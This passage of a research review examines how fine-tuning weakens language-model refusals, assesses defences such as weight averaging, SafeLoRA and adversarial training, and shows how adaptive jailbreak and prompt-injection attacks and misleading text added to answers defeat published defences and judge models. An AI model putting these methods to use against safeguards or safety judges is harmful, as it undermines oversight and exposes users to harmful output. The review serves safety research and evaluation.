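Better settings did not solve the problem on every model. With them, the ASR after training on Dolly fell from 63% to 13% on Qwen2.5 3B and from 49% to 18% on Phi-3, but it did not reach zero. They also reduced the share of complex but harmless requests that Llama-2 handled well from 80% to 75%.

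In one comparison in the paper, fine-tuning on Dolly with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, gave an ASR of 3.7% instead of 16.0%. Eiras and colleagues used LoRA throughout but took their figures for Alpaca and Dolly from Qi's paper, so part of the contrast they draw between task data and everyday instructions may come from the training method. LoRA can't explain why altered data were so much worse than ordinary data, since both runs used it.

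### Averaging the weights

Searching for good settings takes many training runs. Kim and colleagues therefore propose keeping a running average of the weights, called an exponential moving average:

$$\theta_{\text{EMA},t} = \eta\,\theta_{\text{EMA},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after training step $t$, and $\eta$ is the share of the old average that the new one keeps. Suppose a single weight starts at 1.00 and training moves it to 1.20, 1.40 and 1.60. With $\eta = 0.25$, the average after the first step is $0.25 \times 1.00 + 0.75 \times 1.20 = 1.15$. After the next two steps it is 1.34 and 1.53. The average lags slightly behind the trained weight and smooths out sudden jumps.

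After training on Dolly, the attack success rate was 2.7% for Llama-2, 3.1% for Qwen and 1.5% for Phi-3. On Alpaca, averaging reduced Llama-2's rate from 18.5% to 3.1%, while the best settings lowered it only to 8.1%. Averaging also reduced the rate from 45.8% to zero after training on ten examples that Qi's team had written to encourage obedience.

The formula does not explain these results. Kim and colleagues say averaging preserves safety because the average retains information from the original model. But the original weights' share of the average after $t$ steps is $\eta^t$. With $\eta = 0.25$, that share is 1.6% after three steps and about one in a million after ten. A pass through Dolly takes hundreds of steps, so by the end the average should be almost identical to the ordinary fine-tuned weights.

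In another experiment, they updated the average only every tenth step. The original weights should have kept their influence for longer, yet the ASR rose to 12.7%. This result would also make more sense if the procedure pulled the model back towards its original weights at every update, which the formula doesn't do. In a separate test, mixing the original weights into a fine-tuned model lowered its ASR with little effect on usefulness, which suggests that such a pull would help. The method may well work, but anyone who implements the formula as printed may not get the same protection.

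Averaging also has only a limited advantage over methods that use safety examples. One of these, A-GEM, blocks any update that would increase the error on stored safety examples. A-GEM reached a lower ASR than averaging on Dolly, at 0.6%, but its MT-Bench score was 3.81, compared with 4.33 for averaging. Kim and colleagues did not compare averaging with Paraphrase, and the two suit different situations. Averaging needs no safety data, but it protects a model only if whoever runs the training wants to keep the refusals.

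### Is a trade-off unavoidable?

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, approached the question mathematically. They work at IBM and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. They first consider training that minimises the error on the task plus $\lambda$ times the error on a set of safety examples. They prove that the resulting loss of capability, compared with a perfect model of the task, is at most

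$$\lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both}} \hat{D}(x)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big).$$

The sum covers only prompts $x$ that can occur in both the safety data and the task data. $\hat{D}(x)$ is how often the prompt occurs in the safety data, and the last factor measures how much the answers in the two datasets differ. For example, the loss is at most $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.1$ if $\lambda$ is 0.5, a tenth of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, and the answers to them differ by 2.

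If the two datasets share no prompts, the limit is zero. Maths problems and harmful requests would normally have no prompts in common, so the theorem implies that a sufficiently flexible model could learn both datasets perfectly. Even if they do share prompts, an upper limit shows only how bad a trade-off could be. The theorem doesn't prove that a trade-off must occur, so it doesn't justify the word "fundamental" in the title.

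The paper also shows that if training moves the weights by at most $\epsilon_2$ from their original values, the safety error grows by at most $L_s\,\epsilon_2$, where $L_s$ measures how sensitive that error is to changes in the weights. This fits the safety-basin account, but the guarantee is weak when $L_s$ is large. In the experiments, strictly limiting how far the weights could move also made the model learn the task less well. But Chen and colleagues used ORCA-style general instructions as their "safety" data and measured the error on those instead of counting refusals. Their experiments show that a model can forget one dataset while learning another, which is only indirect evidence about harmful requests.

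Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, make a stronger claim. The authors, all at Princeton, argue that the geometry of training can make damage unavoidable even when a task seems unrelated to safety. They assume that refusals depend on a few directions in the space of weights, and that training on the task starts at right angles to them. If the gradient $g$ never changed, the weights would not move in the sensitive directions at all. But the gradient changes as the weights move, so after training for a time $t$ the total movement is approximately

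$$\theta(t) - \theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g.$$

The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second may not. If it doesn't, movement in those directions grows as $t^2$. The damage grows with the square of the movement, and therefore as $t^4$, so training for twice as long would cause 16 times as much damage.

The weakening is "inevitable" only if the second term points in the sensitive directions, which is one of the assumptions. Springer and colleagues did not measure this on a real model because the computation is too large. They did confirm that the sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap between these directions and the weight changes also distinguished most of the damaging datasets from harmless ones, but it did not when they used LoRA.

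The proof in the February 2026 version also has a gap. Its lower limit on the damage subtracts an error term that may be as large as a constant times $t^3$. Early in training, when $t$ is small, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$ (0.001 versus 0.0001 at $t = 0.1$), so the limit can be negative during the period the law is supposed to describe.

If the theory is right, it also matters for defences that keep updates out of sensitive directions, including one from a 2025 paper that Gu, Torr and Ghanem co-wrote. Springer and colleagues argue that such a defence fails over time unless it keeps recalculating the directions, but they did not test it.

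### Conflicting results on maths problems

The Princeton paper opens by stating that fine-tuning on maths problems breaks a model's safeguards. That conflicts with *Do as I Do (Safely)*, which reports an attack success rate of 0% after ordinary training on GSM8K. The Princeton paper's only citation for the statement is the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, which is about solving the problems, not safety. The Princeton experiments provide better evidence.

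In a third study, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) at the National Research Council of Canada fine-tuned four models with LoRA on GSM8K and other datasets, then asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. The table compares the three studies on GSM8K. The Princeton figures are average harm scores from 1 (safe) to 5, and the others are the share of answers that were harmful.

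| Study | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, LoRA | 0% | 0% |
| Springer and colleagues | Llama-3.2 3B, LoRA | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Springer and colleagues | Llama-3.2 3B, all weights | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| Springer and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | 1.24 | 3.63 |
| Springer and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | 1.24 | 3.42 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-3.2 1B, LoRA | 9.4% | 11.2% |
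| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B, LoRA | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Qwen3 4B, LoRA | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, LoRA | 6.8% | 7.0% |

Maths training seriously weakened the safety of only one of these models, the small Qwen3. The Princeton paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but its Llama model's harmfulness score fell slightly after LoRA training on GSM8K.

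The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Eiras and colleagues used $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The Princeton researchers used $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for Llama and $10^{-4}$ for Qwen, and the Qwen rate is five times the Oxford value. Kim and colleagues report that $5 \times 10^{-5}$ was already enough to keep Llama-2's ASR high after training on Dolly. Since the Princeton models differed in both family and learning rate, we can't tell from their results which of the two caused the damage. The Canadian results suggest that Qwen models are not always so fragile.

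The amount of training differed too. The Princeton models were trained on 100 maths problems and the Oxford model on all 7,473. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, while task accuracy kept rising. A short run may therefore end when the model is least safe. That would also fit the Oxford result that more training on rewritten PIQA data made the model less harmful.

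Of these studies, the Canadian one comes closest to independently checking the Oxford finding, but it is not a replication because it used different models, test questions and settings. It supports the finding that ordinary task data rarely do much damage, though it did record some damage. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the smallest Llama gave about 34 more harmful answers out of 1,840, an increase of 1.8 percentage points. After fine-tuning on BoolQ, its share of harmful answers almost doubled, from 9.4% to 17.1%.

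### Lost abilities and rare failures

A fine-tuned model may also give few harmful answers because it can no longer answer properly. After training on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, some of the Canadian models replied to unsafe questions with a single letter or word. Llama Guard, the judge model, labelled many of these replies harmful, so the 48.7% rate measured for Qwen3 4B after training on one such dataset is meaningless. Another judge might count the same replies as safe. Eiras and colleagues did not report how coherent their models' answers were, so this problem could explain some of their zeros, but probably not all, because GSM8K trains a model to write out full solutions.

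Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend choosing training settings by accuracy on the task and only then comparing safety. They used this method to test SafeLoRA, a defence that adjusts the finished LoRA update to lie along the weight change between a model's unaligned and aligned versions. With Llama-3.1 8B on GSM8K, harmful answers fell from 6.9% to 2.5% of the questions with the safest SafeLoRA model, but maths accuracy also fell, from 68.5% to 49.7%. With Qwen3 4B, SafeLoRA reduced harmful answers from 8.5% to 6.9% and raised accuracy from 72.8% to 79.1%, which suggests that the trade-off is not fundamental.

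In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove that limiting the average loss of safety still allows serious failures on some requests. Suppose a model's error on the correct refusal stays the same for 90 requests and rises by 1 for another ten. The average rise is only 0.1, but the model may now answer those ten. In Kim and colleagues' tests, averaging the weights gave a mean harm score of 1.024 over 520 requests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three completely harmful answers would produce about that mean, and so would 12 answers that each scored 2, if all the others scored 1.

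Entesari and Fazlyab of Johns Hopkins University instead limit the share of safety examples on which the model's error may rise by more than a set amount. In their main experiments, the error may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the examples. The method changes a training update only if it would break this limit, and then by as little as needed.

They tested the method on data in which 5% to 50% of the examples were openly harmful, so their results don't show the effect of harmless data. With half the examples harmful, Qwen3.5 4B gave harmful answers to 54.6% of the test prompts after ordinary training on a sentiment task and 34.0% with the method, which lowered accuracy by less than two points. On GSM8K, the method reduced harmful answers from 63.7% to 36.0%, but it also reduced accuracy from 63.3% to 26.7%. The method also preserves only as much safety as the starting model has. An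 initial round of safety training raised Llama-3.1 8B's share of harmful answers from 55.3% to 78.6% instead of lowering it, and the method then kept it near that level.

Their seven baselines include SafeLoRA but not Paraphrase or Kim and colleagues' weight averaging. The Canadian study tested only one defence, SafeLoRA, and the two theoretical papers compared no published defences. These four papers therefore test when fine-tuning does damage, but not whether the two Oxford remedies prevent it.

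## Do defences and tests from image robustness work for language models?

Adversarial training and adaptive attacks both work on language models, though with more complications than on image classifiers. Adversarial training makes the models harder to attack, but it somewhat reduces their ordinary performance and doesn't cover many kinds of attack. Adaptive attacks have exposed weak jailbreak defences much as they exposed weak image defences. Results are harder to measure than with images because a judge model usually decides whether a jailbreak succeeded, and it makes mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from outside the Oxford group.

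### Replacing the image encoder

Many open VLMs, including LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use CLIP to turn pictures into vectors. A more robust CLIP could therefore protect all of them. An early method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to give attacked ImageNet pictures the right class label. This distorted the vectors that the language model had learned to interpret, so LLaVA described even unaltered pictures less well. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues proposed a method without labels, called FARE:

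$$\min_\phi \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(x_i+\delta_i) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ is the new one. PGD searches for the change that moves a picture's vector furthest from the original encoder's vector for the clean picture, and training then reduces that distance. Clean pictures keep nearly the same vectors, so the rest of the VLM needs no retraining. The method takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

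An attack with a budget of 4 cut LLaVA's caption score on MS-COCO from 115.5 to 3.1 with the ordinary encoder, and from 102.4 to 40.9 with a FARE encoder trained for that budget. The score, CIDEr, measures overlap with captions written by people and can exceed 100. Accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 74.5% to 0% with the ordinary encoder, and from 68.3% to 30.5% with FARE. FARE therefore lowers performance on images that haven't been attacked by about a tenth, and an attacker can still remove more than half of what remains.

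FARE did better against attacks that try to make the model output an exact text. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six texts on 25 pictures each, with 10,000 attack steps per picture. LLaVA produced the target text every time with the ordinary encoder and never with FARE. But *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found that such attacks largely succeeded against FARE at a budget of 8.

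For jailbreaks, Schlarmann and colleagues used the attack by Qi and colleagues. The table shows how many of 40 harmful requests succeeded.

| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | Budget 16 | Budget 32 | Budget 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| FARE | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

The protection held against perturbations well above the training budget of 4. However, LLaVA complied with about a third of the requests even without an attack, and a robust encoder can't make the language model refuse requests it never learned to refuse. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and say it may overestimate robustness.

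Later researchers looked for larger gains by dropping FARE's main constraint, that the encoder stay close to the original CLIP. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) argues that this constraint limits how robust an encoder can become. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch on attacked pictures and their captions. It labelled 60.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly at a budget of 4, compared with 35.4% for FARE, and 74.8% of clean pictures, compared with 70.8%. Their model is larger and learned from far more data, so the training method may explain only part of the gain.

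Malik and colleagues made the comparison fairer by using an adversarially pretrained encoder the same size as FARE's. The next table gives LLaVA's average caption scores and question accuracies at a budget of 8. The strong attack uses several reference answers and attacks surviving pictures again at higher numerical precision.

| Encoder | Captions: clean / standard attack / strong attack | Questions: clean / standard attack / strong attack |
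|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 / 5.1 / 1.1 | 54.5% / 12.5% / 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 / 39.0 / 13.0 | 48.5% / 25.9% / 14.2% |
| Adversarially pretrained | 96.1 / 64.1 / 41.6 | 51.9% / 32.5% / 25.9% |
| Adversarially pretrained, plus adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 / 65.3 / 43.5 | 49.4% / 34.0% / 30.2% |

FARE's caption score under the strong attack was a third of its score under the standard one, so the choice of attack matters as much here as it did for image classifiers. The pretrained encoder was more robust than FARE and did better on clean pictures. Malik and colleagues also report that their robust models produced much less toxic text under visual jailbreaks, even though they weren't trained against jailbreaks.

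Adversarial training of the whole VLM works only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP, the clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and the score under the strong attack fell to zero. Wang and colleagues also ended up with a model that no longer worked. Fine-tuning only CLIP takes less compute, but refinements to that approach have brought smaller gains. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports improving on FARE by 1.8 caption points and by 1.4 percentage points on questions at a budget of 8.

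Robust encoders have other drawbacks. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on naturally difficult pictures and found that robust versions of CLIP usually did worse than the ordinary one. With robust encoders, LLaVA's output also included more objects that weren't in the picture. On a test of this, Malik and colleagues measured F1 scores of 86.4 with ordinary CLIP, 77.1 with FARE and 83.4 with the pretrained encoder.

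None of this training addresses text-prompt attacks or FigStep, an attack that writes the harmful request into the picture. An encoder that represents pictures faithfully would presumably pass those words on to the language model.

### Training on altered internal vectors

Searching for written attacks makes adversarial training on text slow. R2D2, an early method, used GCG during training and needed 2,565 forward passes to make one attacked example. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues avoided the search by altering the vectors into which the model converts the tokens. Their method, CAT, minimises

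$$-\log p(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log p(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p(y_u \mid x_u).$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ a refusal and $\hat y$ a harmful answer. Ten gradient steps find the change $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer most likely. The first two terms then train the model to refuse despite this change, and the last term trains it to keep giving good answers $y_u$ to ordinary requests $x_u$. The procedure took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

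An image classifier trained this way faces the same kind of change in training and in testing, whereas a language model is trained on altered vectors and then faces written attacks. CAT moves each token's vector by only 5% to 10% of the average vector's length, which, as with CroPA's altered prompts, is probably too little to turn one word into another. The training objective therefore doesn't guarantee that the protection extends to written attacks, and only tests can show whether it does.

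Adversarial training often protected language models in tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, which used 40 harmful requests and models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The rewriting attack PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against a Zephyr model trained with CAT and 40% against one trained with R2D2. Phi-3 resisted every attack they ran on it when trained with CAPO, a variant of CAT based on preference training. But PAIR still succeeded often against the CAT-trained versions of Phi-3 and Mistral.

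Gemma became more robust only when the fine-tuning included attacks; the same fine-tuning without them had no such effect. Training with one attack step made Gemma about as robust as training with ten, but slightly less useful. In image classifiers, by contrast, one-step training can fail completely.

CAT somewhat lowered scores on general knowledge tests. Models trained with it also learned the style of the training requests, which were mostly commands. They tended to refuse requests in that style, even harmless ones, and to accept requests phrased differently, even harmful ones. The problem was worse with R2D2, which refused "Tell me a story". Common knowledge tests don't reveal this problem because they usually present questions outside the chat format. Eiras and colleagues saw a similar dependence on format when they mixed plain safety examples into fine-tuning data.

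Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, altered activations deeper in the model, at four layers. The table gives their results for Llama-3 8B, with MMLU accuracy measuring ordinary performance and an ASR for each attack.

| Version of the model | MMLU | PAIR | GCG | Most successful of six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
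| As released | 63.8% | 8.9% | 19.7% | 48.8% |
| More refusal training | 63.9% | 14.3% | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| Refusal training with altered token vectors and activations | 61.3% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 6.8% |

The adversarial version lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points and took nine times as much computation as plain refusal training. The last row combines two kinds of altered vectors, so it doesn't show how much the deeper layers contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues still found working jailbreaks by hand. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on these methods by giving more weight to the hardest attacked examples, and reports lower attack success rates with similar computation.

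### Testing against attackers who adapt

Jailbreaks found by hand on a model with near-zero ASRs suggest that the automated tests were too weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined how common this is by retesting 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, adapted general search methods to each defence, ran them with ample computing power, and held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

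Most of the 12 defences had originally reported ASRs near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them:

- Two defences that change the prompt to emphasise the user's task went from ASRs as low as 1% under a fixed set of attacks to more than 95%.
- One defence that trains the model on known attacks went from 2% to 96%, and another, Circuit Breakers, reached 100%.
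- Three of four filters that screen for malicious text let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.
- A defence that relies on a hidden check had an ASR of 76% when the attacker didn't know about the check and 95% when the attacker did.

Croce and colleagues had found the same pattern when they retested image defences. Some of those defences, such as the anti-adversary layer, were added to an adversarially trained network, so considerable robustness remained when they failed. Most of the language defences had no comparably robust model underneath.

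Testing is also harder with text. Image researchers have strong automated tests in PGD and AutoAttack, but Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on text unreliable. In a selected set of cases, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contest participants together succeeded in all of them. A language-model leaderboard that relied on a standard attack, as RobustBench does, would therefore miss failures that people can find.

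Nasr and colleagues connect the failure of the trained defences to earlier image work, in which training on a fixed set of attacks gave classifiers little lasting protection. Training on new attacks computed as the network learned worked better, but only against the kinds of attack it included. CAT and latent adversarial training use this second approach, but neither was among the 12 defences. They might resist attacks better, but complete protection is unlikely because some jailbreaks already work against them.

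Some defences are still useful despite this result. Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't limit the attacker's computing power, and they still consider filters worthwhile against unsophisticated attempts. Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to images made ordinary LLaVA about as robust as models with robust encoders, even when the attacker averaged gradients over many noisy copies. They recommend this defence only against attackers who don't have full knowledge of it, because the gains did not extend to fully adaptive white-box attacks.

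### When the judge is wrong

Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. Most researchers use a judge model instead, which can introduce two kinds of scoring error that hardly arise in image classification. The judge's miss rate is the share of harmful answers it labels safe, and its false-alarm rate is the share of safe answers it labels harmful.

Francisco Eiras, who had by then moved from Oxford to the company Dynamo AI, tested four such judges with Zemour and colleagues in *Know Thy Judge* (2025). They had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in other styles. People who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. But when the answers read like stories, the HarmBench judge missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70% and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard missed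 slightly fewer answers, but its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%.

The researchers also added text to the answers to mislead the judges, leaving the harmful content in place. WildGuard, the most accurate judge in the original test, missed all 50 harmful answers. The HarmBench judge missed fewer at first, but missed 94% when the added text was long enough.

Suppose an attack succeeds in 200 of 1,000 attempts, a true ASR of 20%, and the HarmBench judge raises no false alarms. With a miss rate of 12%, the judge detects 176 of the harmful answers, so the reported ASR is 17.6%. If the answers read like stories, the miss rate is 36%, so the judge detects 128 and the reported ASR falls to 12.8%, though the model is just as harmful.

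False alarms push the figure up. For a true ASR $p$, a miss rate $m$ and a false-alarm rate $a$, the expected report is

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)\,a.$$

The HarmBench judge's false-alarm rate was 22% on the original answers and 14% on the stories. The reported ASRs would be

$$0.2 \times 0.88 + 0.8 \times 0.22 = 35.2\%, \qquad 0.2 \times 0.64 + 0.8 \times 0.14 = 24.0\%.$$

Both are above the true 20%. A "defence" that only made the model write like a storyteller would seem to cut the ASR by about a third. Correcting for the judge's known errors could make the estimate less accurate, because applying the original error rates to the 24.0% gives an estimated true ASR of $(0.24-0.22)/(1-0.12-0.22)$, or 3%.

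These error rates depend on which answers are in the test. For example, a HarmBench judge gave LLaMA-2 an attack success rate of 0% on one set of requests in *Do as I Do (Safely)*, so a false-alarm rate of 22% can't apply to plain refusals. The difficult cases are answers that partly comply, or that sound harmful but aren't.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concentrated on such cases. Its researchers had people label 6,642 answers to attacks, all of which one judge had flagged as harmful. Only 1,437 of the answers, or 22%, were harmful. The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but the counts are clear. Four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time on a balanced selection. The coin-flip comparison doesn't apply to all answers, because the selection left out everything the first judge had called safe, including most obvious refusals.

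False alarms matter most when an attacker makes many attempts and one flagged answer counts as a success. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. In one comparison from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a repeated-sampling attack had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

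A published ASR is a minimum for an image classifier, but for a language model it may be too low, because the attack was weak or the judge missed harmful answers, or too high, because of false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues, for instance, estimated that in some cases most of the answers their judge had marked as successful jailbreaks were false alarms, so their models may be more robust than the ASRs in the table would imply.

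*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven language models and found that their ranking depended on how it measured success. Giving an LLM judge better instructions may not help much. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the stated definition of safety conflicted with their built-in assumptions.

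Using several judges does not always solve the problem either, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found cases in which nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict. It recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request and correcting the ASR with human labels. Restricting the test to the 41 requests that judges handled best raised their average accuracy, but only to 70%.
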